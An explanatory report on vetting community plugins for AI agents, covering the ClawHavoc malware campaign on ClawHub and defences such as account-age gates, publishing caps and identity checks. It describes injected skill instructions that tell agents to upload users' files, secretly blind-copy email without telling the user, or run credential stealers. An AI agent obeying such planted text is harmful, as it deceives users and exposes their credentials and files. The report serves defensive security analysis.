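# Vetting community-contributed plugins for AI agents by votes, account age, identity checks and review

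## What agent plugins are and how a malicious one reaches a user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages through accounts its user has connected. A plugin is a third-party add-on that extends what the agent can do. Users find plugins in marketplaces, also called registries, which are public catalogues where strangers can publish. Vetting a marketplace means deciding which publishers and plugins to admit, how prominently to show them, and when to take them down.

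The best-documented marketplace is ClawHub, the plugin registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. According to figures in Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), ClawHub grew from under 2,000 plugins in January 2026 to nearly 50,000 by April. Within weeks of its launch, it suffered a malware campaign that several security firms investigated independently.

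### What a plugin contains

ClawHub mainly distributes skills. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions to the agent in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and further instruction files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

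An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in 2024. Each tool has a description and a fixed set of parameters, so the agent calls a defined operation, such as searching a calendar between two dates. A skill instead gives the agent free-form directions to follow. An MCP server may run on the publisher's machines or the user's.

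Packaged plugins bundle several of these parts, which can include skills, settings that connect the agent to an MCP server, and hooks. Hooks are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as before every tool call. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one package whose hooks watched every action the agent took and sent the results to an outside server. Another package included a configuration that connected anyone who installed it to the attacker's workspace.

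At start-up, an agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md file and follows its instructions, which may include opening other files or running scripts. The agent receives a script's output but not its code.

A malicious plugin runs inside an agent that already has the user's access. According to Snyk (2026), a software-security company, a skill on OpenClaw inherits a command shell on the machine, read and write access to files, the credentials in configuration files and environment variables, the ability to send email, Slack and WhatsApp messages, and a memory that lasts between sessions. An attacker who gets a skill installed can use this access without exploiting a software flaw.

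Li and colleagues describe the problem as a consent gap. A is the set of all actions open to the agent, and D is the smaller set that a skill's author declares. The user reads the declaration and approves D, but the skill receives A. The publisher can then use any action in A but outside D (written A \ D) in all later sessions without another prompt. The approval also attaches to the skill's identity rather than to the version the user read, so it still applies after the content changes. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill presented as a GIF converter, which downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files while returning normal-looking output to the agent.

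How much damage a plugin can do depends on the software that hosts the agent. On Anthropic's Claude API, a skill runs inside a sandbox, which is a walled-off environment. In the coding agent Claude Code, the same skill runs with the user's full privileges, although isolation is now available as an option. A skill's author can list the tools it needs in an optional header field, which Claude Code applies when it authorises tool use but Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores. A marketplace therefore cannot tell from the files alone how much damage a plugin could do on a given user's machine.

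### Why written instructions are harder to judge than code

A program that steals passwords has to open the password file and then open a network connection. An analyst can find both calls in the code and trace the data between them, but a skill's prose instructions contain nothing comparable to trace. The effect of an instruction depends on the model that reads it, the user's request and the rest of the conversation. To decide whether an instruction is hostile, an analyst also has to know what the skill is supposed to do, and the only statement of that is a short description by the skill's author.

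Li and colleagues point out that skills do not separate instructions from data. The model receives the publisher's instructions and any text the skill fetches as the same kind of input. Database designers solved a related problem by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that data can never run as a command.

Hostile instructions can look ordinary, as two of the skills that Liu and colleagues examined show. One was a 484-line copy of a legitimate presentation skill, to which the attacker had added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup script". The script uploaded the user's file to the attacker. The other told the agent to add an outside address to the blind-copy field of outgoing email and not to mention it. An office tool might normally make backups or copy email to an archive address, so only the destination shows that these instructions are malicious.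 Of 632 flaws that the researchers labelled in 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% in executable code. One publisher's 85 near-identical skills strongly influence that split because they contain more than half of the flaws, but most of the flaws were still outside the code that a code scanner is built to check.

The text under review may also be just a link to instructions stored elsewhere. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, describes a skill for Moltbook that downloads its instructions again from a server every few hours. Whoever runs the server can change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill, without publishing a new version for anyone to check.

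Code is also a hazard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, studied 31,132 skills and found that the odds of a security weakness were 2.12 times as high for skills that bundled scripts as for those that didn't. A vetting system has to read a skill's written instructions and code together, because attackers usually use harmless-looking instructions to direct the agent to harmful code.

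### The path from publisher to user

A marketplace has several points at which it can stop a bad plugin, and a different kind of evidence is available at each.

| Stage | Vetting that acts there | Evidence it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher account | Account-age gate; identity verification | Registration date; control of a name or domain; legal identity |
| Upload | Scanner; curated review | The files, and the author's account of their purpose |
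| Search and ranking | Popularity signals | Votes, stars, downloads, installs |
| Installation | Warning labels; the user's own judgement | The listing page and whatever files the user opens |
| Update | A fresh scan or review | The new version, and how it differs from the old |
| Report and removal | User reports; moderators | Complaints and outside research |

In early February 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old. Snyk found no security review, no code signing (a cryptographic mark that ties a file to its author) and no sandbox by default. OpenClaw has since added checks at upload. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each listing now has an audit page that combines results from two scanners built for agent plugins (SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G), the malware service VirusTotal and a risk analysis. Users see the result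 as a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. OpenClaw advises them that a Pass does not replace their own judgement.

Some marketplaces have no upload stage. The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com crawl public GitHub repositories and list the skills they find, so their operators have no natural point at which to refuse a skill.

People look at stars and download counts when choosing a skill. The agent picks among installed skills by comparing the user's request with each skill's description. Because the publisher writes that description, an attacker can tailor a listing both to attract users and to get the agent to select the skill.

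Installation copies the files into the agent's environment, which makes the last two stages in the table weaker than they look. The user's approval of the earlier version carries over to an update. Removal takes down the listing, but Li and colleagues note that the skill format gives marketplaces no way to revoke copies already on users' machines. During the February campaign, ClawHub began hiding any skill after three different users had reported it, which protects people who search later but not those who have already installed the skill.

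### ClawHavoc

The timeline in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) begins on 27 January 2026 with a fake trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Attackers published 28 malicious skills over three days, then a second wave of 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Meanwhile, Oren Yomtov of the security firm Koi (2026) worked with an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, which they named ClawHavoc.

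The campaign's skills posed as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 auto-updaters and 17 connectors for Google Workspace, along with 29 skills whose names copied or misspelled that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. The documentation was long and professional, and it claimed under a heading such as "Prerequisites" that the skill would not work without a helper program. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive and its password. The archive was encrypted so that scanners could not look inside. Mac users got a line to paste into the terminal. It displayed a plausible installer address, then decoded a hidden command that fetched a program from the attackers' server and ran it.

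On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it takes browser data, system keychain passwords, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, SSH keys (which give access to other computers), command histories and documents from common folders. The Windows program logged keystrokes and could capture API keys, the codes that give software access to paid services.

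Koi counted six skills separately from the main campaign. Two hid a backdoor inside working code, where it ran during normal searches. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which holds the user's keys for paid AI services, to a public web address. The other three used a fake helper with a different name, but their Mac version downloaded its payload from the same server address as ClawHavoc. Koi therefore seems to have separated these three by technique more than by operator.

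Nobody has published a count of victims. OpenSourceMalware put downloads from the most prolific account at almost 7,000. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, reports 14,285 downloads of 60 packages from another account. Those packages were still reachable on 5 February, after ClawHub's maintainers had begun removing skills by hand. A download led to an infection only if the fake prerequisite was also run. The removals did not end the campaign. When ClawHub took down a fake command-line tool on 3 February, Snyk found a renamed variant with nearly 100 installs. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found two skills that a publisher had uploaded on 17 May, when ClawHub was already scanning submissions. They used the same prerequisite trick but pointed to a new server.

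Three totals for the episode circulate, 341, 824 and 1,184, and they differ in what they include. Koi's audit, around 1 February, found 341 malicious skills among the listings then live. Koi kept scanning as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills, and its update of 16 February reported 824, including some with new disguises such as fake security scanners. Antiy's total of 1,184 dates from 5 February. Antiy went through ClawHub's upload history, so its total includes packages that moderators had already taken down. It covers everything malicious from twelve accounts, including skills that Koi had classed separately from ClawHavoc.

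Later writers often give 1,184 as the size of the campaign. Li and colleagues write that ClawHavoc "compromised" that many skills, which suggests that attackers broke into existing skills, but the uploads were new. It also makes no sense to divide 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that Antiy found live on 5 February, because 1,184 counts every malicious skill ever uploaded, and most of those were gone from the catalogue by then.

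### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than seventy.

| Source | Registry and date | Method | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, live listings, about 1 February 2026 | Audit of every listing; a researcher validated each finding | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, historical copy, 3 February 2026 | Automated scan, then confirmation by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
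| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Pattern search, test runs of the suspects, two human reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from the registry and the date. Koi looked at a small, new catalogue at the height of an attack on it. Unit 42 cites an even higher early figure from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Koi's own figure had fallen to about 7.7% by its update, because the catalogue had nearly quadrupled while the number of malicious skills had a little more than doubled. Liu and colleagues sampled two other registries, which index skills from across GitHub and did not suffer the February wave.

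Snyk's figure is harder to reconcile with Koi's, as both teams studied ClawHub in the same week. The gap probably comes from what each team was ready to count as confirmed. Snyk's count of 76 cannot include most of the 354 malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware had already found under one account, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it an undercount. Their detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, which is close to Koi's 11.9%, so the two teams may well have seen much the same material.

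The estimate from Liu and colleagues is a lower bound on the number of malicious skills. They searched all 98,380 skills for 14 patterns associated with known attacks, using text rules for code and a language model for instructions, and flagged 4,287. They then ran each flagged skill in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, planted fake credentials and watched for theft. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 762 cases, and two reviewers agreed that 157 were malicious. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run, so any malicious ones among them would have passed as benign.

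The researchers also rechecked a sample of 413 suspects that they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed because they unfold over several sessions. Applied to all 4,130 unconfirmed suspects, that rate implies about 80 malicious skills on top of the 157 confirmed. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the test's 60 seconds. If even a small part of this dormant code was malicious, the true total would be several times 157, though dormant code alone does not prove malice.

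At each end of the range, a single actor accounts for most of the malicious skills. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit leaves 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues traced 85 of their 157 malicious skills to one publisher, and without that publisher their rate drops to about 0.07%. The share of malicious listings therefore mostly reflects how many copies a few attackers uploaded before someone stopped them. It is a poor guide to the number of attackers and to a user's own risk, which depends on which listings people install.

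Some much higher published percentages count skills with security weaknesses, whether or not they are malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues reported that 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability, counting careless code and excessive permissions as well as deliberate attacks. Snyk found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills and at least one issue of any severity in 36.8%, or 1,467 skills. Snyk calls those 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its report's headline but confirms only 76 in the text.

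### Four attackers to plan for

Bulk uploaders lose little when a listing is removed, because publishing another copy takes almost no effort. One ClawHub account published 28 versions of the same auto-updater under names that differed only in a random suffix, and VirusTotal (2026) found that all 314 of the account's skills it had analysed were malicious. This repetition also makes bulk uploads easier to detect. The largest actor in the data from Liu and colleagues reused the same 26 lines in all 85 of its skills, which a simple comparison between submissions would have caught.

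An impersonator relies on someone else's reputation. Some crudely misspell a known name, as in clawhubb and cllawhub. The actor with the 85 templated skills went further, imitating a different brand in each, across 15 industries, and assuring users that their credentials would never leave their hands. A faithful copy of a real product's skill can be harmless on the day of upload, so the marketplace needs to establish who is entitled to the name as well as check the files.

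An attacker can publish a clean plugin, wait for it to gather installs, and then make it malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a case from July 2026 on skills.sh, a large registry run by Vercel. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation, getpaperclipai, that imitated paperclipai, the maker of a popular AI tool, and copied its whole repository. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide with instructions for agents to download and run a credential stealer, and that day the skills ranked eighth on the trending list. By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. That figure combines six or more related skills and does not count separate users, so the number of victims is unknown. The same attacker twice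 tried to spread the malware through PyPI, the main repository for Python software, and both times defenders there spotted the package within two hours.

The attacker in that case waited only six days. That was enough because the skills could earn a record while they were harmless and keep it after they turned malicious. The attacker was also an impersonator, which shows that the types overlap.

An attacker can avoid the wait to build up a new account by taking over an established one. The attacker steals a publisher's credentials, or claims a name that its owner has abandoned, and then delivers malware as a routine update to people who have already installed the plugin. Evidence from agent marketplaces is thin so far. None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues analyse began with a stolen account, and the main reason to expect such thefts is their long record at PyPI and at npm, the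 equivalent repository for JavaScript. The threat still matters to the design of a marketplace because a stolen account keeps its age, verified name and download counts.

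## Requiring publisher accounts to be a minimum age

Account age is the easiest thing for a marketplace to check about an unknown publisher. Publishers sign in to ClawHub with a GitHub account. According to the 2 February version of OpenClaw's documentation page *ClawHub* (2026), that account must be at least one week old before it can publish, a rule meant to "slow down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors".

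That date fell on the last day of ClawHavoc's second wave. The page gives no start date for the rule, so it is unclear whether the campaign's accounts had to meet it. The publisher whose two skills Unit 42 traced to 17 May almost certainly had to, and still got both listed.

### One week or two

*Clawhub Publish Howto*, an April 2026 guide by the publisher bbj375767338-arch, quotes an error message that gives a different figure: "GitHub account must be at least 14 days old". The guide attributes the limit to GitHub, but OpenClaw's documentation presents it as ClawHub's own condition for publishing.

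No official page from the following months confirms the 14-day minimum. The edition of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* in the May release still gave one week. By July, the page gave no number, only the requirement that an account be "old enough to pass the upload gate". The error message comes from the running software, and documentation often lags behind software, so ClawHub may well have doubled the minimum by April without updating the page.

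Some age rule probably still applies, though the current threshold is not public. The notes for ClawHub's *0.19.0* (2026), released on 3 June, list repairs to the age check. One repair makes the check look up accounts by GitHub's permanent account number, since a username can pass from one account to another. In November, OpenClaw's *Publishing* described the whole upload process without mentioning age, but OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* still listed "upload-gate" among the states that can keep a skill from appearing.

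### What the wait achieves

A minimum account age stops people from opening a GitHub account and publishing the same day. It works best against people who haven't planned ahead, such as someone who reads about ClawHavoc and decides to copy it. It also makes bans somewhat more effective, because a banned attacker with no spare account must open a new one and wait the full period before publishing again. GitHub may find and suspend the new account during that wait.

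If the account sits idle, though, GitHub has little evidence to judge it by. The main evidence comes from its registration, such as a dozen sign-ups from one network address in an afternoon.

The age check also counts from the day an account was registered on GitHub and ignores its activity on ClawHub. An account from 2019 that has never published a skill passes immediately, regardless of who controls it now. ClawHub could count from an account's first sign-in to the marketplace instead, which would also delay bought and stolen accounts, but every experienced developer would have to wait too.

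A minimum age for organisations would have delayed the July attack on skills.sh but not otherwise changed it. The attacker had clean skills listed three days after creating the imitation organisation and made them malicious six days later. If skills.sh had required the organisation to be a week old before listing its skills, the same plan would have taken 13 days instead of nine. Under a two-week rule, it would have taken 20.

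### Why free accounts undermine a per-account rule

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many by creating or buying many accounts. John Douceur of Microsoft named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks. These networks guarded against bad participants by spreading copies of data or work across several machines, assuming that each identity had a different owner. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one owner could always pass as many, except under unrealistic conditions.

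Part of Douceur's argument applies to age gates. Suppose a network tests each identity by making it use some resource, such as computing power. If every identity has to pass the test at the same moment, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as ten participants. If the tests happen at different moments, the attacker can reuse the same machine and pose as any number. A test therefore limits false identities only if it requires a resource that one party can't use for many identities at once. A minimum account age doesn't meet that condition, because one person can let a hundred accounts age at the same time.

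ClawHub does have central authorities: its own operators and GitHub. But a GitHub account is free and requires little more than an email address, so it is weak evidence that its owner is a separate person. This weakens every rule that counts accounts, including those meant to protect users. For example, ClawHub automatically hides a skill when more than three different users report it, and OpenClaw allows each user 20 open reports at a time. One person with four accounts could therefore hide 20 legitimate skills, at least until a moderator intervened.

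### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker wants to publish N malicious listings and the marketplace bans each account after k of them. The attacker needs N/k accounts, rounded up. If the minimum age is T days, the attacker can register all of them on the same day and start publishing T days later. Doubling T delays the attack by another T days but doesn't change the number of accounts needed, while halving k doubles that number.

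A longer wait has two smaller effects. First, an attacker who keeps replacing banned accounts needs more accounts ageing at once. Someone who loses two accounts a day needs 14 ageing under a one-week rule and 28 under a two-week rule, though they register two a day in either case. Second, GitHub has more time to suspend accounts. If a share q of the accounts survives the wait, the attacker has to register N/(kq) accounts. For example, if GitHub suspends a fifth of them, an attacker who needs 12 accounts has to register 15.

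ClawHavoc used only 12 accounts to publish the 1,184 packages that Antiy counted, an average of about 99 per account. One account published 677 of them (57%), and the other 11 averaged 46 each. With a longer minimum age, ClawHavoc would have needed 12 older accounts. The table shows how that number grows if ClawHub bans accounts sooner. The last column assumes a price of $2 per account, taken from an advertisement discussed below.

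| Malicious listings per account before a ban | Accounts needed for 1,184 listings | Cost at $2 an account |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (ClawHavoc's average) | 12 | $24 |
| 10 | 119 | $238 |
| 5 | 237 | $474 |
| 1 | 1,184 | $2,368 |

For comparison, renting the Mac malware used in the ClawHavoc campaign costs at least $500 a month. Accounts become a serious expense for such a campaign only when the marketplace bans each one after a few listings.

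This arithmetic applies to bulk uploaders, who need many listings because each one attracts few victims, but it matters little for an attacker who needs only one successful listing. Based on counts from Antiy and OpenSourceMalware, one ClawHavoc account drew about twice as many downloads with 60 packages as another did with several hundred. The attacker on skills.sh used a single organisation.

### Buying, stealing or building an old account

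An attacker can buy an account that has already aged. *Stargazers Ghost Network* (2024), by the security firm Check Point Research, describes a group that ran more than 3,000 GitHub accounts to spread malware and make malicious projects look popular. In 2023, the group advertised an account with an "aged" repository for about $2. That is one seller's asking price, and it doesn't show how many such accounts a buyer could get or how long they would last. Even at ten times the price, 12 accounts would cost $240.

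An attacker who is already stealing credentials can get old accounts with no extra work. ClawHavoc's Mac malware took browser data and SSH keys, and many OpenClaw users are developers whose browsers are signed in to GitHub. Each infected computer could therefore give the attacker an old account with a real history to use for the next round of uploads.

Other attackers are willing to wait far longer than any marketplace could require. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account and began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained on the mailing list that the project's only maintainer was too slow. Over the next year the maintainer gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could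 have given its makers access to servers around the world. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a few weeks later while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

Jia Tan's account was about three years old by then and had a long record of real work. An operation like that makes sense when one piece of software is installed on enough valuable machines, as a very popular agent plugin could be.

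### The cost to newcomers

Most professional developers already have a GitHub account old enough to meet the requirement. It delays people who open an account to publish their first skill, and OpenClaw attracts many people new to programming. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Vincent Koc, the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, recalled that a good proportion of the accepted first-time contributions to OpenClaw's own code came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve. A week's wait may make some of them lose interest. There are no public figures on how many publishers, honest or malicious, the requirement has turned away.

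The check has also failed for reasons unrelated to a publisher's account age. ClawHub looks up each account's creation date through GitHub, which limits the number of lookups. ClawHub's *Troubleshooting*, in a copy from June 2026, lists failed uploads caused by exceeding that limit. According to bbj375767338-arch, ClawHub also sometimes told owners of young accounts that they had exceeded a rate limit, even though the same message showed 179 of 180 requests still available. Newcomers who believed the message would retry every minute when they actually had to wait several days for their accounts to reach the minimum age.

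As a remedy, the guide recommended that publishers supply their own GitHub access token and showed them how to save it permanently in a plain-text settings file. ClawHub's scanner rated the guide benign but warned that this practice increased the risk of exposing the token. Malicious skills also look for this kind of credential.

The best argument for keeping a minimum age is that it takes the marketplace almost no effort and requires no judgement about anyone. It stops the least prepared attackers and slows the return of those with no spare accounts, which helps while moderators are still working out the nature of the attack. Koi's audit came about five days after ClawHavoc's first uploads, so a one-week delay is worth having in a similar attack. The case for a second week is much weaker, because honest newcomers wait twice as long while attackers who plan ahead can register their accounts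 a week earlier.

A marketplace could also make the delay less annoying without shortening it. ClawHub now holds each release as pending until automated checks finish, and users can't find it in search or install it before then. It could accept a new account's first skill on the day of upload and keep it pending for the rest of the week, so that the author could get the scan results and fix any errors while waiting.

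### Limiting what each account can publish

Because the number of listings per account matters so much, a marketplace can limit it directly. A publishing guide on ClawHub mentions a cap of, for example, five new skills an hour. Another ClawHub listing is a tool that queues a publisher's skills and uploads them at that rate.

An hourly cap limits an attacker only if bans come quickly. With a cap of r listings an hour and a ban after D hours, k is at most r × D. At five an hour, an account can publish 10 skills if it is banned after two hours, and 240 if it is banned after two days. Under the same cap, ClawHavoc's largest account would have needed about five and a half days to publish its 677 packages. If the 12 accounts had split the work equally, they could have published all 1,184 in 20 hours.

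A cap on a new account's total listings would be stricter, because it would limit the account no matter how long a ban took. If publishers could list only two plugins until they had built up a clean record, ClawHavoc would have needed 592 accounts. Few honest beginners would mind, as long as they could ask for an exception.

Figures from Maven Central, the main repository for Java software, show that honest publishers rarely need large volumes. *Maven Central Publishing Limits*, from the repository's operator, Sonatype, sets the limits where the top 10% of publishers by volume begin, which is 7 a month for releases. The 99th percentile is 50 a month. These releases include new versions of existing software, so the number of entirely new packages is presumably lower. ClawHavoc's largest account published more than 13 times as many packages as that 99th-percentile figure in less than two weeks.

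Sonatype gives publishers who exceed a limit a 30-day grace period and lets unusual projects apply for an exemption. That suits a policy aimed at heavy use of the service, but a grace period that long would be useless against a malware campaign that ends in ten days.

The social network Bluesky set its cap high enough that no human user should ever reach it. Each account gets 5,000 points an hour, and creating an item, such as a post or a like, uses three, so an account can create about 1,666 items an hour. A plugin cap set the same way would be much lower, because nobody writes hundreds of useful plugins in a day. However, some publishers maintain large catalogues, which OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* allows if the listings are distinct, maintained and used by real people.

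The same policy forbids creating or rotating accounts to get around bans and publisher limits. To enforce this, ClawHub has to recognise when several accounts belong to one person. Repeated text and shared server addresses can reveal a bulk uploader, but a careful attacker can vary both.

### Holding a whole account after one bad upload

Another way to lower k is to restrict all of a publisher's uploads when one is detected. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, in a copy from May 2026, says that when the scanner for known malicious patterns flags a skill as malicious, ClawHub hides all of that publisher's skills, and the publisher's later uploads start out hidden.

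If the scanner catches a share s of malicious skills, and each catch is independent of the others, an attacker gets on average (1 − s)/s skills through before the first catch. A scanner that catches one in five would let through four on average, and the hold would then hide those four as well. In real campaigns the catches aren't independent, because the skills are often near-copies and a scanner that misses the first is likely to miss the rest.

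This rule hurts honest publishers with many skills. If the scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless skills, again independently, someone with 50 skills has about a 40% chance of having the whole catalogue hidden by a false alarm. Administrators can lift a mistaken hold, but until then users can't find the skills. OpenClaw's later *Moderation and Account Safety* has softer wording, under which a severe finding can put either the publisher or the single listing on hold.

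ClawHub also checks each publisher's listings daily for patterns of abuse. A publisher who crosses the threshold for a possible ban gets an automatic warning and a deadline, and ClawHub may act automatically if a later check gives the same result. The warning period protects honest people who publish a lot, but it would leave an abusive bulk uploader active for days, so OpenClaw reserves the right to skip the warning when abuse is obvious.

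### Privileges earned through a record

A marketplace can also require new publishers to do something useful before it gives them full privileges. English-language Wikipedia combines this with an age rule. An account must usually be at least four days old and have ten edits before its owner can create an article directly.

Requiring work has an advantage over requiring a wait, because an attacker can age many accounts at once but has to do the work for each one. If an account takes five hours of effort to qualify, 12 accounts take 60 hours and 592 accounts take nearly 3,000. Combined with a low limit for new publishers, that would have made a campaign on ClawHavoc's scale laborious.

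The calculation depends on the work being hard to fake, and OpenClaw's experience with its own code suggests it may not be. The project gave contributors badges showing how many of their proposed changes it had accepted. Koc told GitHub that people began copying other contributors' proposals to collect merges and look trustworthy to the maintainers. Some contributors also ran automated systems that opened hundreds of proposals at once. AI agents can now do much of the routine work that used to make a contribution record hard to build, so 60 hours of apparent effort may take an attacker very little time.

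OpenClaw's maintainers responded by giving less weight to contribution counts. They now look for evidence in the proposal itself, such as screenshots of tests, a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the AI agent, and an explanation of how the change fits the rest of the project.

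## Verifying the publisher's identity

Evidence such as a test transcript helps a maintainer judge one contribution, but it doesn't show who sent it. Identity verification means checking that a publisher controls a name or domain, or is a particular legal person.

Marketplaces verify publishers' identities to stop impersonators and to keep banned attackers from returning under new accounts. Requiring proof that a publisher controls stripe.com protects well against someone posing as the payments company Stripe, but a banned attacker can pass the same kind of check by buying another domain. A passport check makes it harder for the banned attacker to return, but someone with a genuine passport can still give a plugin a misleading name.

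### From a login to a passport

A login is the weakest proof of a publisher's identity. When a publisher signs in to ClawHub, GitHub confirms that they can use a particular GitHub account. This can show that two versions of a plugin came from the same account, but not who holds the account, how many others they have or whether they bought it.

Control of a code repository or web domain is stronger evidence of identity. The MCP Registry, the official catalogue of MCP servers, accepts either a GitHub login or proof of control over a domain, and the choice determines the plugin's name. Someone who logs in as alice on GitHub can publish only under io.github.alice. To publish under com.example, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in the domain settings of example.com or in a file at a fixed address on the site. The publisher's software then signs a timestamp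 with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. Users can see from the plugin's name which check the publisher passed.

This proves control of the domain at the moment of login, but not that the domain belongs to the company a user has in mind. Anyone can buy a plausible domain for about ten dollars. The attacker who created getpaperclipai on GitHub would have been entitled to the name io.github.getpaperclipai. A former employee who kept an old private key can also log in until someone deletes the matching record, because the registry tries every valid key it finds in a domain's settings.

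Organisation verification checks whether a person may act for a group. The MCP Registry used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name, and so overwrite its existing listings. It now requires publishers to have the Owner role. This confirms their authority within the GitHub organisation, but anyone can create a GitHub organisation and give it a company's name.

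The strongest identity checks use a government document or a company registration. A verification service typically compares a photo of someone's passport with a live picture of their face, or looks a company up in an official register. Passing shows that the person or company exists and that someone presented convincing evidence of being that person or representing that company. The evidence may still be stolen or rented, and a legal name may be misleading.

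In 2017, security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a verified company name can mislead users. Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an Extended Validation certificate for its website, which required the issuer to check that the company legally existed. Browsers then displayed the company's name next to the site's address, or instead of it. This cost $177 and took less than an hour of Carroll's time. Every document was genuine, but the company had no connection to the payments firm Stripe. Carroll would have failed a check for control of stripe.com, so a marketplace worried about impersonation needs that check even if it already asks for documents.

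### What the main directories ask for

According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, every public submission must come from an individual or business with a verified legal identity, depending on whose name will appear on the listing. Reviewers compare this identity with the plugin's name, website, support contact, privacy policy and terms. This gives a person the chance to notice, for example, that an unrelated "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky has submitted a plugin linking to stripe.com.

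When a publisher submits a GitHub repository to Anthropic's plugin directory, Anthropic's portal checks with GitHub whether the publisher's account can push changes to it. The portal repeats the check before the publisher can publish the plugin, relist it or turn on automatic publishing. This stops a stranger from submitting someone else's repository, but an attacker can still copy the repository and submit the copy, because the attacker can push to that. Anthropic also scans each version and, by default, has a reviewer publish it.

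A verified name in the MCP Registry provides less assurance, because it doesn't show that anyone has approved the program. The registry stores descriptions of servers, while the programs themselves are usually hosted elsewhere, such as on npm or Docker Hub. MCP Registry's *Package types* describes a further ownership check on those programs. For example, a Rust package's public documentation must include the server's registry name, which prevents a stranger from listing the package as their own. But MCP Registry's *Moderation policy* describes the catalogue as quite permissive, with removal only for illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

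| Directory | What a publisher has to show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, skills | A GitHub login with permission to publish for the chosen owner | Who controls the account |
| ClawHub, plugin packages | The same, and a name prefix that matches the owner | Whether the owner is the organisation it appears to be |
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain, or the Owner role in a GitHub organisation | Legal identity |
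| Anthropic | Permission to change the repository | Whether the repository is an original or a copy |
| OpenAI | A verified personal or business identity | Whether the documents belong to the person who used them |

ClawHub has two rows because it distributes both skills and what it calls plugins, which are packages that follow npm's naming conventions and can run code inside the agent's software.

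### Tying a release to its source

A login or domain check establishes who may publish. Trusted publishing adds evidence about where a particular release came from. It ties the release to a named code repository and to a workflow, the automated script that builds and uploads the software. OpenClaw gives the procedure for ClawHub's packages:

1. The publisher uploads the first version in the ordinary way. This creates the package and establishes who may manage it.
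2. A manager names the GitHub repository and workflow file that may upload later versions.
3. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement that identifies the repository and the workflow.
4. ClawHub compares the statement with the manager's settings and accepts the upload if they match.

The main benefit of trusted publishing is that the publisher no longer has to store a long-lived access token, a code that lets software publish on the owner's behalf. MCP Registry's *GitHub Actions* warns that an organisation's registry token can overwrite any server the organisation has listed, so a stolen token can do a lot of damage. GitHub's statement works only briefly and only for the named workflow, so a thief could do much less with it.

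Proof of origin doesn't show that a release is safe, or even that it matches the code visible in the repository, since a workflow can download other material while it runs. An impersonator can set up trusted publishing for a copied repository, and someone who takes over a genuine repository can publish malware with valid proof of origin.

ClawHub's version also still requires a token for every first upload and for any release that starts automatically when the developer marks a new version. Only later releases that someone starts by hand can go without one. Anyone who steals a token can publish without using the workflow. npm addresses this by letting a package's owner turn off publishing by token.

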